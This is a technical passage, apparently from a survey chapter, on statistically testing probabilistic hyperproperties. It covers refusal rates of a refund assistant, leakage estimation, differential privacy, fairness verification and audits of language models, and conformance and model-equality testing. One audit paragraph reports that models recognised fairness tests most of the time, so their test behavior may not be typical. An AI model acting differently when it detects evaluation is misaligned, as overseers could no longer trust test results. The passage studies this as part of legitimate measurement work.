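For such formulas, Wang and colleagues refer to the algorithm in the earlier paper on HyperPSTL by Wang, Zarei and colleagues. It draws outer runs and tests the inner condition for each, which gives a list of yes-or-no verdicts. The algorithm doesn't need all of them to be right. If each of 300 independent verdicts is wrong with probability 1%, more than eight are wrong with a probability of only about 0.4%. The true number of phrasings that meet the condition is then within eight of the observed number, and the algorithm tests the outer threshold against the less favorable end of this range. (The published formula for the range has "min" and "max" swapped, so taken literally it would never allow a decision.)

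The inner tests are Clopper-Pearson-type tests without an indifference region, so they take very long when a refusal probability is close to 0.25. If the phrasings' probabilities are spread smoothly across 0.25, a few are so close to it that the *average* length of an inner test is infinite.

An indifference region makes the claim practical to test. Suppose the shop draws 314 phrasings, tests each with Wald's sequential test for a threshold of 0.25 and a half-width of 0.02, and accepts the assistant only if every phrasing passes. If at least 1% of requests used phrasings with a refusal probability of 0.27 or more, and each of those phrasings passed by mistake at most 5% of the time, all 314 would pass with probability below 5%. The inner error rate for wrong passes can therefore stay at 5%. As in the comparison of many phrasings, only the permitted rate of false alarms has to be divided among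 the phrasings, which here leaves about 0.016% for each.

The test takes about 280 answers to pass a phrasing if its refusal probability is 0.20, and about 470 if it is 0.22. The next table compares this test with the other methods at an error rate of 5%.

| Claim about refusals | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Average over all requests, to within 0.02 | 4,611 |
| Fewer than 1% of requests use a phrasing with probability 0.27 or more | 90,000–150,000 |
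| Maximum over 100 listed phrasings, to within 0.02 | 1 million |
| Maximum over unlisted phrasings, to within 0.02, if the tail is regular | 17 million or more |

The claim about 99% of requests can be true even if one customer in 10,000 uses a phrasing that always leads to a refusal. Unlike the fitted maximum, the claim needs no assumption about phrasings that the sample missed, but the sampled phrasings must come from the same distribution as the customers' requests.

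## Estimating information leakage from samples

A password check and a program that prints the password both violate probabilistic noninterference. Distinguishing them requires measuring how much an observer learns about the password from the output.

We can also ask how much the refund assistant's decision helps someone who sees only that decision work out which phrasing the customer used. Suppose both phrasings are equally common, and phrasing B is typical of customers who write in a second language.

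### Measures of leakage

Shannon leakage, or mutual information, is the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret X once the output Y is known. In bits, it is

`I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )`

and it is zero exactly when the secret and the output are independent. For the refund assistant it is 0.0014 bits, out of the one bit needed to identify the phrasing.

Bayes vulnerability is the probability that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. It is 0.5 before the observer sees the decision. After seeing it, the observer's best guess is A for an approval and B for a refusal or an escalation, and this guess is right with probability 0.35 + 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.52. The min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio 0.52/0.5, or 0.057 bits.

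A gain function extends this to other stakes by assigning a payoff to each combination of guess and secret. If a wrong guess loses twice what a right one gains, the observer should guess only when at least two-thirds sure. The strongest evidence, an escalation, makes phrasing B only 54.5% likely. An observer who can abstain always will, so the leakage is zero by this measure.

The next table adds two programs, each with a secret PIN that is equally likely to be any of 10,000 values. The first program compares the PIN with a fixed guess, and the second prints the PIN.

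| System | Shannon leakage (bits) | Success of one guess, before and after | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | 0.0014 | 0.5 and 0.52 | 0.057 |
| PIN check | 0.0015 | 0.0001 and 0.0002 | 1 |
| Program that prints the PIN | 13.3 | 0.0001 and 1 | 13.3 |

The refund assistant and the PIN check leak almost the same amount by Shannon's measure. The PIN check doubles the chance of a correct guess, but the refund assistant raises that chance by more percentage points.

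Shannon leakage is an average, so it can also make a serious leak look small. Suppose an assistant's hidden instructions contain one of a million equally likely discount codes, and the assistant reveals the code in one conversation out of a thousand. The Shannon leakage is only 0.02 bits, but an attacker who sees one conversation is, on average, a thousand times as likely to guess the code on the first try.

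All these numbers are for one run. An observer who sees 100 independent decisions for the same phrasing can identify it about 67% of the time, and one who sees 1,000 can identify it about 92% of the time.

### HyperPCTL's leakage formula

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use the same pair of programs, a check and a program that prints the secret, to motivate a formula that limits leakage:

```
∀σ ∀σ′ .
    ( for every output l:  P(F l_σ) ≤ log|L| / log|H| )
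  ∧ ( for every output l:  P(F l_σ) = P(F l_σ′) )
```

Here |H| is the number of secrets and |L| is the number of outputs. The second condition requires every secret to lead to the same output probabilities, so any program that satisfies it leaks nothing. Both PIN programs violate it, so the formula can't be used to rank them.

Under the first condition alone, the PIN check would fail and the program that prints the PIN would pass, although printing the PIN leaks more. The bound for the PIN check is log 2 / log 10,000, or about 0.075, and the program fails because each PIN leads to one of the outputs with probability 1. The program that prints the PIN has as many outputs as secrets, so its bound is 1 and it passes. A program that always outputs 0 has a bound of 0 and fails, although it reveals nothing.

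HyperPCTL can express a proper limit if there are few outputs. When all secrets are equally likely, the output multiplies the success of a single guess by the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any secret gives to that output. For the refund assistant, a limit on this factor is

```
∀σ₁ ∀σ₂ ∀σ₃ . (init_σ₁ ∧ init_σ₂ ∧ init_σ₃) →
    P(F approve_σ₁) + P(F refuse_σ₂) + P(F escalate_σ₃) ≤ 1.05
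```

The largest possible sum is 0.70 + 0.22 + 0.12 = 1.04, so the formula holds. The sum is 2 for the PIN check and 10,000 for the program that prints the PIN. However, the formula needs one quantifier per output, which is impractical for the last program.

Quantitative Hyper-Logic avoids this and also allows unequal secrets and other gain functions. Ahmadian and Torfah write the observer's expected gain after seeing the output as

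`E π₀ . MAX π₁ . E π₂~obs(π₀,π₂) . g(π₁,π₂)`

The run π₀ supplies an output, π₁ supplies the guess, and the inner expectation averages the gain over runs with the same output as π₀. If g is 1 for a correct guess of the phrasing and 0 otherwise, the value is 0.52. Dropping π₀ and the condition gives 0.5, the value before any observation. The logic can express the difference between these two values, but it can't express Shannon leakage.

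The password experiment with SVHyper estimated only the value before any observation. This value measures how predictable the users' passwords are, and it would be the same even if the login program printed them.

### Counting and correcting

The simplest estimator runs the system n times with randomly drawn secrets, counts each combination of secret and output, and puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This "plug-in" estimate tends to be too high, because chance fluctuations look like dependence. If every combination is possible, the average excess is approximately

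`(|X|−1)(|Y|−1) / (2n)` nats

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of secrets and outputs, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With two phrasings and three decisions, the excess is 1/n nats. For 1,000 answers in total it is 0.001 nats, as much as the true leakage. Estimates of Bayes vulnerability have the same problem. With 100 answers per phrasing, the plug-in estimate would average about 0.53 even if the phrasing had no effect.

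Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic (2014), in *LeakWatch*, describe a tool that applies this correction to Java programs. It works as follows:

1. It runs the program until it has at least four times as many runs as there are combinations of secret and output, no new values are turning up, and the corrected estimate has settled.
2. It tests for zero leakage. If the secret and the output are independent, 2n times the plug-in estimate in nats follows a chi-squared distribution with (|X|−1)(|Y|−1) degrees of freedom. An estimate within the range expected in 95% of such cases counts as no evidence of a leak.
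3. Otherwise, it subtracts the excess and computes a confidence interval.

For the refund assistant, the test in step 2 would need about 4,900 answers in total to detect the leak 80% of the time. Even with 10,000 answers, the confidence interval would be about 0.0014 ± 0.0013 bits.

The paper defines leakage in bits, but its formulas for the excess and the chi-squared test are correct only in nats. With the estimate in bits, the test would report a leak for one in eight refund assistants that leak nothing, instead of one in twenty.

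In one experiment, LeakWatch examined a Java version of the dining cryptographers protocol with four diners. After 2,600 runs, it estimated that the public messages revealed 1.15 of the two bits needed to identify the payer. The leak came from the payer's tendency to announce late, because the payer also had to send payment details to the waiter. The contents of the messages were harmless. The min-entropy leakage, estimated from 6,080 runs, was 0.47 bits, which raises the chance of guessing the payer in one try from 25% to about 35%. When Chothia and colleagues made every diner wait 100 milliseconds before announcing, the tool detected no leak in 5,700 runs.

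An earlier tool, leakiEst, works on recorded data from any system. Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic used it in *A Tool for Estimating Information Leakage* to test electronic passports, which took longer to reject a replayed message if it had been recorded from the same passport. This allowed an attacker to recognize a passport, and leakiEst detected the leak from 100 observations. Padding the response times to make their averages equal did not remove the leak, because the distributions still differed. For Greek passports, leakiEst missed the remaining leak in 7.5% of tests with 500 observations, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, missed it in 72%. Equalizing the average length of the refund assistant's answers could likewise leave a leak in how the lengths vary.

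### When some combinations are impossible

The correction is wrong if some secrets can never lead to some outputs. Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018) derive a more general correction in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*. For ordinary sampling, it amounts to replacing (|X|−1)(|Y|−1) with the number of pairs of secret and output that can occur, minus |X|, minus |Y|, plus 1.

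In the example, eight cryptographers sit at three overlapping tables, and one of them lies. The true leakage is 0.503 bits, all of it about whether any of the cryptographers paid, which the protocol is supposed to reveal. LeakWatch estimated 0.362 bits. There are nine secrets and eight outputs, but only 36 of the 72 combinations are possible, so the old formula subtracts 56/(2n) nats instead of the correct 20/(2n). At 50,000 runs, this mistake would lower the estimate by less than 0.001 bits. LeakWatch probably stopped after a few hundred runs, since its minimum for this example is 288.

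Biondi and colleagues' main contribution is a way to sample only part of a program. Their tool, HyLeak, divides the program at its branches and estimates whether exact analysis or sampling takes less computation for each part. It adds up the parts' probabilities for each combination of secret and output before computing the leakage, because the leakage of a whole program is not the sum of the leakages of its parts. The errors of the sampled parts add up, so HyLeak can assign more runs to the parts that contribute most to the uncertainty. If the output of a part doesn't depend on the secret, the tool samples that part for one secret and reuses the result for the others.

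These are some of the errors with 50,000 runs, in bits:

| Program | True leakage | Error, sampling only | Error, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk from a secret location | 2.07 | 0.046 | 0.0003 |
| Random selection from eight secret bits | 1.1 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Electricity use of five households | 0.587 | 0.623 | 0.295 |

The advantage is largest where the program's structure determines most of the leakage. In the last row, even the hybrid estimate is 50% too high. A language model agent often has ordinary code around the model, for example a rule that escalates every refund above a certain amount. A hybrid method could compute the effect of such rules exactly and use sampling only for the model.

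### Outputs that hardly ever repeat

Counting fails when the observer sees the assistant's full text. Suppose we sample 500 answers for each of the two phrasings, and all 1,000 are different. Each answer then occurs with only one phrasing, so the plug-in estimate of the leakage is one bit, even if the phrasing has no effect on the answers.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the Bayes risk, which is 1 minus the Bayes vulnerability after the observation, by training a classifier to guess the secret from the output. A nearest-neighbour classifier guesses the most common secret among the most similar outputs in its training data, so it can handle outputs it has never seen. With a suitable number of neighbours, its error rate approaches the Bayes risk as the training data grow.

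How quickly it does so depends on whether similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. Cherubin and colleagues report how many examples each method needed to get within a 5% margin of the true risk:

| System | Counting frequencies | One nearest neighbour | Growing number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets with a little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets with more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
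| Neighbouring outputs always from different secrets | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

They designed the last system so that the nearest-neighbour methods would do badly on it. No estimator is fastest on every system, and none is guaranteed to reach a given accuracy from a finite sample without assumptions about the system. Their tool therefore runs several estimators and picks the one that converges first.

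For the refund assistant, the tester would have to define "similar", for example by a distance between numerical representations of two texts. A poor definition would make the estimate converge more slowly, but it would not make the tester find a leak that doesn't exist, provided the error is measured on fresh answers. If a classifier guesses the phrasing correctly for 58% of a large fresh sample, the true Bayes vulnerability is at least about 0.58. An accuracy of 50% would not rule out a leak, because another classifier may do better.

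A test can require far fewer runs if the tester knows what to look for. For the assistant with the discount code, LeakWatch's minimum would be about four trillion runs, since there are a million possible secrets and at least as many outputs. A tester can instead put a fresh random code into the instructions for each conversation and search the answer for it. If the assistant reveals the code once in a thousand conversations, 3,000 conversations will detect the leak with 95% probability. The search would miss a code that the assistant had translated or spelled backwards.

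### Testing for violations of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn from any single output, however rare, whereas the measures above average over outputs. If we treat the phrasing as the database entry, the refund assistant satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 1.2, or about 0.18, where 1.2 is the ratio of the escalation probabilities under the different phrasings.

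To refute a claimed value of ε, a tester needs only one pair of databases that differ in one entry and one set of outputs whose probabilities differ by more than the permitted factor. The test has three steps:

1. Run the procedure on both databases and look for a set of outputs with a suspicious ratio.
2. Run it again on both and count how often the output falls in that set. Without fresh runs, the search in step 1 would turn chance fluctuations into violations.
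3. Report a violation if the first probability exceeds e^ε times the second by more than sampling error can explain.

Suppose a polling firm promises ε = ln 2 but uses the coin-tossing survey from the HyperPCTL paper, where participants whose true answer is "yes" say "yes" with probability 3/4, and those whose true answer is "no" say "yes" with probability 1/4. About 330 simulated answers from each group are enough to detect the violation 99% of the time, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

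Confirming differential privacy is much harder. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring databases and every set of outputs, and testing one pair gives no information about the others. Even for a single pair, tests can miss a rare failure. If a faulty program prints the participant's true answer, marked as such, once in a million runs, it violates the definition for every ε. Observing this failure with 95% probability takes about three million runs, and a rarer one would take more. Samples also can't confirm the survey's true value, ε = ln 3, because the survey meets that limit with no margin for sampling error.

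A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the permitted probability, so it tolerates failures rarer than δ. A finite test can then confirm the requirement for one pair of databases and a short list of outputs, if the requirement holds with some margin. But the tester still needs several times 1/δ runs to rule out failures only slightly more frequent than δ.

How long a run takes also depends on which procedure is supposed to be private. A program that answers database queries may take milliseconds per run. When the claim concerns a language model's training data, the randomized procedure is training, so 330 runs on each of two datasets would mean training 660 models. Sampling more text from one trained model doesn't help, because all of it comes from a single training run.

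## Testing the fairness of random classifiers and decision policies

If phrasing B is more common among customers who write in a second language, the assistant's sensitivity to wording also produces a gap between groups of customers. Suppose 60% of second-language customers use phrasing B, and 20% of the others do. The chance of a refund is then 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.676 for second-language customers and 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.692 for the others. The gap between the groups is 0.016, smaller than the 0.04 gap between the phrasings, because both groups use both phrasings.

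### Group fairness as a formula

Group fairness requirements compare rates like these. No single decision can violate them, so they are probabilistic hyperproperties. To write them in HyperPCTL, one gives the model a starting state for each group. The first random step draws a customer from that group, and the later steps draw the assistant's answer. After the premise ∀σ ∀σ′ . (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) →, three common requirements are:

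```
Demographic parity:  P(F approve_σ) − P(F approve_σ′) ≤ 0.05
Four-fifths rule:    P(F approve_σ) ≥ 0.8 · P(F approve_σ′)
Equal opportunity:   P(F (qual_σ ∧ approve_σ)) · P(F qual_σ′)
                     ≥ 0.8 · P(F (qual_σ′ ∧ approve_σ′)) · P(F qual_σ)
```

The four-fifths rule is a US guideline for hiring. Equal opportunity compares only qualified people, for whom the label *qual* must hold until the decision. The formula multiplies across the inequality instead of using a ratio of conditional probabilities. Some authors define demographic parity by a ratio and equal opportunity by a difference. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also covers conditional statistical parity, which compares people who share some relevant background factor. With the numbers above, the refund assistant's ratio is 0.98, so it easily meets the first two requirements.

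### The person drawn and the answer drawn

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. Each starting state now stands for one person, and the formula covers every similar pair:

```
∀σ ∀σ′ . (init_σ ∧ init_σ′ ∧ similar) →
    P(F approve_σ) − P(F approve_σ′) ≤ 0.05
```

Here *similar* stands for a condition on the two states' labels, such as "identical except for the name". The refund requirement from the earlier sections has this form, with the two phrasings instead of two people.

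A random classifier has two sources of randomness, the choice of person and the answer that person gets. Demographic parity averages over both. Individual fairness averages over the answers to each person separately and then takes the worst pair of people. In Quantitative Hyper-Logic, demographic parity is a difference between two expectations, while individual fairness has MAX quantifiers over people in front of expectations over answers.

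*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) suggests another formula for individual fairness, which requires that two similar people get the *same* outcome with high probability. This works for deterministic programs. But suppose one lender approves every applicant with probability 1/2, and another always approves applicants with even file numbers and rejects the rest. If file numbers are unrelated to similarity, two similar applicants get the same outcome half the time from either lender, even though only the first lender treats everyone alike. Only the formula that compares probabilities distinguishes the lenders, while demographic parity accepts both.

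The two kinds of chance also affect how to sample. Suppose half the applicants have an approval probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5. The estimated approval rate has a standard deviation of 0.014 with one answer for each of 1,000 applicants, but 0.024 with ten answers for each of 100 applicants. Sampling new people is therefore better than repeating answers when testing group fairness. Testing individual fairness requires repeated answers for each person, and therefore a nested estimate, unless the classifier is deterministic, in which case one answer per person is enough.

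### Integration over a population model

FairSquare, Albarghouthi and colleagues' tool, checks group fairness using the code of a decision program and a population model, a second program that generates random applicants. It translates both programs into one logical formula. The applicants who belong to the minority and get hired form a region in a space with one dimension for each random attribute. An SMT solver finds boxes inside this region, whose probabilities are easy to compute and add up to a lower bound on the region's probability. Boxes outside the region give an upper bound. The tool stops when the bounds show whether the ratio of hiring rates is above or below the fairness threshold, so its answer has no error probability.

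In one example, the hiring program never reads an applicant's ethnicity. It still fails to meet a required ratio of 0.9, because it relies on college rankings and minority applicants in the model tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. The program passes after a change that gives work experience five times as much weight.

FairSquare's method doesn't scale to large models. It exceeded the 15-minute time limit on four of 39 benchmark problems. Two of those four involved a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units. Today the method could at most check the fixed rules around a language model.

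### Sampling until the bounds are tight enough

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, replaced integration by sampling. Their tool, VeriFair, draws people from each group, runs the classifier on them, and keeps an interval around each group's approval rate. After n samples, the half-width is

`ε(δ, n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n )`

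which is valid with probability 1 − δ whenever the tool decides to stop. VeriFair combines the intervals into one for the ratio and stops when that interval excludes the threshold. Bastani and colleagues assume a deterministic classifier, but the bound also works for random answers if every sample is a new person with one new answer.

With an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair solved all 39 problems in under 200 seconds each and was faster than FairSquare on 30. It also checked a classifier of hand-drawn sketches. The classifier and its population model had 16 million parameters in total, and the check took 28,000 samples and about ten minutes. The true ratio was about 0.59. When the required ratio was 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours, and when it was 0.59, VeriFair had not returned an answer after 96 hours.

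VeriFair needs only the classifier's outputs, so it would work on a language model. Newer anytime-valid intervals for two proportions serve the same purpose and handle ratios directly.

Bastani and colleagues also propose a version of individual fairness that VeriFair can test, which requires the condition to hold for most random pairs of people. This is much weaker than requiring it for every pair. If only one random pair in a thousand consists of similar people, a classifier could treat the two people in every such pair differently and still pass a requirement that 99% of pairs meet the condition.

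### Monitors for decisions as they arrive

A monitor observes a system in use and updates an interval after every decision. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues combine and extend their 2023 monitors. For demographic parity, the monitor pairs each decision about one group with a decision about the other and averages the differences.

It offers two kinds of 95% interval. A *pointwise* interval is valid only at a time fixed in advance. A *uniform* interval is anytime-valid, meaning it holds at all times simultaneously, so anyone who intends to act on the first alarm needs this kind. After 10,000 pairs, the published formulas give ±0.027 for the pointwise interval and ±0.062 for the uniform one.

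The monitor's updates took 13 to 54 microseconds on average in simulations of bank lending and college admission. The number of decisions it must observe is a bigger obstacle if it can't observe the system's full state, for example if it has access to applicants' groups but not their credit scores. The monitor then needs an upper bound on the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes until the system's starting state has little effect on its current state. In a lending model with 171 states, the available bound was so loose that estimating demographic parity to within 0.1 would have required about 10¹² observations.

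### A group that is 1% of applicants

Suppose a minority makes up 1% of a lender's applicants, and the lender approves 5% of the majority and 4% of the minority. The table gives approximate sample sizes for 99% confidence.

| Goal | Minority applicants needed | All applicants, as they arrive | All applicants, with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference to within 0.01 | 2,580 | 258,000 | 11,400 |
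| Ratio to within 10% | 17,700 | 1.77 million | 62,800 |

The second column assumes that the tester uses every applicant who arrives. Conditioning on the group multiplies the number of arrivals needed by 100, because 99 of every 100 decisions concern the majority, whose approval rate is soon known precisely. Using the ratio multiplies the number by another seven, because approvals are rare. Testing equal opportunity would multiply it by a further five if a fifth of each group were qualified and the approval rates stayed the same.

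A tester who can submit applications can submit equal numbers from both groups, which cuts the total number needed by a factor of 23 to 28. VeriFair does this by drawing people from the population model and discarding those from the wrong group before the classifier runs, which takes little time if the population model is fast. A monitor can't choose who applies, so it has to wait until enough people from each group have applied.

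When approvals are rare, we need many samples even if we can choose whom to sample. VeriFair's bound requires especially many because it doesn't account for the lower variance of estimates when rates are near zero. To show that the ratio is above 0.7, it would require about 1.1 million answers per group, compared with about 16,000 under the normal approximation. Since the true ratio is exactly 0.8, no sample, however large, can settle whether this lender meets the four-fifths rule.

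### Decisions that change the population

A refused loan can affect an applicant's credit score and therefore the next decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish three quantities for such a process: the average of the actual outcomes, the average of the probabilities behind them, and the current probability. These can differ considerably. If a lender approves everyone with probability 1/2, the approval rates of two groups of 100 applicants each will still differ by at least 0.10 about 18% of the time. If the gap between the groups' approval probabilities grows steadily from 0 to 0.10 over 10,000 decisions, the average gap over those decisions is 0.05, half the current one.

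A monitor can measure the fairness of past outcomes with a running count. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can predict the long-run average without assumptions about how the process changes, because a lender that has refused everyone so far may start approving everyone tomorrow. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) assumes a known change function, which gives the effect of each lending decision on average credit scores. A monitor can use this function to track the gap in scores between two groups over time. For real borrowers, someone would have to estimate the function, and the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

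Other tools intervene in decisions, including the fairness shields described in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). These shields change decisions as little as possible while keeping a measure of bias below a threshold at the end of a set period. But a group requirement can be met in ways that are unfair to individuals. The simplest enforcer in Cano and colleagues' paper approves the next case if the approval rate so far is at or below the target and refuses it otherwise. This keeps the rate on target, but each applicant's result depends only on their place in the queue.

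### Audits of language models

Most audits of language models send the same application twice and change only a sign of group membership, such as the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 24,024 pairs of applications for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. All the later models had either no significant gap or a gap in the opposite direction, the largest being 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

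Paired tests can detect such small gaps because only pairs with two different decisions contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 such pairs, 953 in favor of the White name and 443 in favor of the Black name. The standard error of the gap was about 0.15 percentage points. It would have been about three times as large with unrelated applications and a callback rate of 50%.

Gao and colleagues used temperature 0, at which a model always selects its most likely next token. This largely removes randomness from the answer, but it also changes what is being tested. If a model would output "yes" with probability 0.70 for one name and 0.66 for the other, at temperature 0 it outputs "yes" for both, and the gap of 0.04 disappears. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the gap grows from 0.02 to 1. The result therefore doesn't carry over to a system that samples its answers.

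Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, an extended sample put an upper bound of 0.052 positions on any ranking penalty, below the 0.067 that an earlier study had reported. In lending and triage, the audit could have missed a penalty of that size. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. When asked what an undisguised test was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so their behavior in such tests may not be typical.

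The result of a fairness test also depends on which outcome it compares. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports 267,936 evaluations of mortgage applications by four open models, with each applicant placed in both a mostly White and a mostly minority neighborhood. It concludes that audits should examine the reasons for denials, because these can show disparities even if approval rates look equal. A formula for such an audit needs a separate label for each reason and a separate comparison for each label.

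### Whose population?

A group fairness result holds only for the population that the tester assumed. The 39 benchmark problems combine 13 classifiers with three population models. VeriFair found all 13 classifiers fair when the applicants' attributes were independent of each other, but seven of them failed under both models in which attributes were related.

One reply is to standardize the assumption. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposes that a government agency publish a population model, for example from census data, and that every organization be required to test against it. This would make results comparable, but a lender's applicants may differ considerably from the census population.

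Bastani and colleagues suggest running the test on real people as they arrive, which needs no population model. But an unfair system may then stay in use until the test detects it. For the lender above, measuring the ratio to within 10% would take 1.77 million applicants, and the population could change in the meantime.

Comparing matched pairs keeps other differences between the groups from affecting the result. In a side experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, a raw difference of 0.32 rating points shrank to 0.01 once they compared the groups on the same applications. But the average gap still depends on which applications the auditor chose. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 base profiles in each domain, and Agarwal and colleagues drew theirs from records of applications that lenders had denied. An organization that already uses such a system could probably get the best available sample by resubmitting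 its own recent applications with only the group changed. That test measures only the direct effect of the group label, so a hiring program that relies on college rankings would still pass.

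## Testing whether a system matches its model

A proof about a Markov chain applies to a real system only if the two behave alike. Similarly, if a shop tests its refund assistant and then switches to a cheaper provider for the underlying language model, the test results still apply only if the new provider's model behaves like the one the shop tested.

Engineers call such a match conformance. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) defines two random systems as conforming if, for every property in a given set, the probabilities that a random run has the property differ by less than a tolerance c. The definition also covers one system under two conditions. The paper's example is Volkswagen's engine software, which behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. The requirement that phrasings A and B get the same treatment also compares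 one system under two conditions.

No single run can violate conformance, so it is a hyperproperty. To write it in HyperPCTL, one places the model and the system side by side as a single Markov chain with no transitions between the two halves, and labels their starting states *model* and *system*:

```
∀σ ∀σ′ . (model_σ ∧ system_σ′) →
    P(F approve_σ) − P(F approve_σ′) < c
  ∧ P(F approve_σ′) − P(F approve_σ) < c
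```

The formula needs both lines because the premise fixes which run comes from which half. If there are several prompts, the premise must also require both runs to start from the same prompt.

### A die made from coin tosses

In the version of HyperPCTL for Markov decision processes, each quantifier can name its own model, so the extra labels are unnecessary. Dobe and colleagues used this to ask whether tosses of a fair coin can imitate a six-sided die:

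```
∃κ . ∀σ(die) . ∃σ′(κ) . init_σ →
    init_σ′ ∧ P(F one_σ) = P(F one_σ′) ∧ … ∧ P(F six_σ) = P(F six_σ′)
```

The die is a Markov chain that moves to each of six final states with probability 1/6. The coin model has seven states where a toss takes place, and the scheduler κ picks the two states each toss can lead to. A scheduler that satisfies the formula is therefore a procedure for simulating the die.

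Knuth and Yao published such a procedure with seven tossing states in 1976. The solver found a suitable scheduler in every setting, in 15 to 80 seconds, and one of its solutions uses only six tossing states. Essentially the only six-state procedure tosses the coin twice, starts again if both tosses are tails, and otherwise uses a third toss to choose between two faces. Each face then has probability (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6. The procedure averages 11/3 tosses, the same as Knuth and Yao's.

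The formula has no tolerance, so rounding can change the result. An earlier version of the tool stored 1/6 as a rounded number, and Dobe and colleagues warn that some of its published results may therefore be wrong. The later version computes with exact fractions.

### The distance between two curves

Engineers often care about an infinite family of properties, such as "the system reaches its target within t seconds" for every t. A run that reaches the target within t seconds also does so within any longer time, so the probability of satisfying the formula rises with t. Plotted against t, this probability is the cumulative distribution of the arrival time. Two systems conform if the largest vertical gap between their curves, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is below c. For the refund assistant, t could be the number of tokens before the decision.

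The test by Wang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw new runs from both systems and record when each run reaches the target.
2. Compute δ, the largest gap between the two observed curves.
3. Compute the confidence, which for n runs from each system is roughly 1 − 2e^(−n(δ−c)²).
4. If the confidence is high enough, answer "conform" if δ is below c and "don't conform" if it is above. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

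For 99% confidence, this takes about 5.3/(δ − c)² runs from each system. The table shows some published results. The first comparison is between a detailed and a simplified model of a Toyota engine, and the property is how soon the air-fuel mixture comes within its working range. The second is between a conventional lane-keeping controller for cars and a neural network with 45 neurons per layer that imitates it.

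| Comparison | Tolerance c | Observed distance | Conform? | Runs, 95% confidence | Runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine models | 0.05 | 1.00 | no | 8 | 16 |
| Engine models | 0.40 | 1.00 | no | 19 | 39 |
| Lane keeping | 0.05 | 0.36–0.38 | no | 73 | 130 |
| Lane keeping | 0.25 | 0.37–0.42 | no | 250 | 950 |
| Lane keeping | 0.40 | 0.36 | yes | 3,600 | 10,000 |

A few dozen runs were enough to reject the simplified engine model, although its developers had presented it as representative of the detailed one. A simplified model of a solar power plant was rejected just as quickly, as was a lane-keeping network with only 30 neurons per layer.

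Wang and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large network can replace the conventional controller, but the evidence seems thin. The network passed only with a tolerance of 0.40, which would allow 90% of the cars with one controller to be back near the center of the lane while only 51% of the cars with the other controller are.

The published error guarantee also has two weaknesses. Like the Clopper-Pearson test for HyperPSTL, the procedure takes a bound meant for a number of runs fixed in advance and applies it after every batch, so the chances of error accumulate. The formula in step 3 also comes from a distribution that is correct only if the two true curves coincide, but the test uses it for curves that are about c apart. Bounding the error of each curve separately avoids the second problem but takes about 12/(δ − c)² runs from each system, a little more than twice as many.

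### Model Equality Testing

Most users reach a language model through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text. The provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with less precision) or by running a smaller model under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks which model an API serves by comparing two samples, one from the API and one from a reference, such as the published weights run on the auditor's own computer.

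Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel k, a measure of how similar two answers to the same prompt are:

`MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 · E k(x, y)`

Here x and x′ are reference answers, and y and y′ are answers from the API. If the distributions are equal, so are the three averages, and the MMD is zero. To judge whether an observed MMD is too large to be due to chance, one can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the MMD each time.

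If the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the averages are agreement probabilities. With enough samples, a test using this kernel would detect any difference, but long answers rarely repeat, so a small sample may contain no matches. Gao and colleagues instead use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

This kernel cannot detect some differences. Suppose the reference model answers "approved gladly" or "refused regretfully" with probability 1/2 each, and the API answers "approved regretfully" or "refused gladly", also with probability 1/2 each. Each word has the same probability at each position in both systems, so the MMD is zero even though they share no answers.

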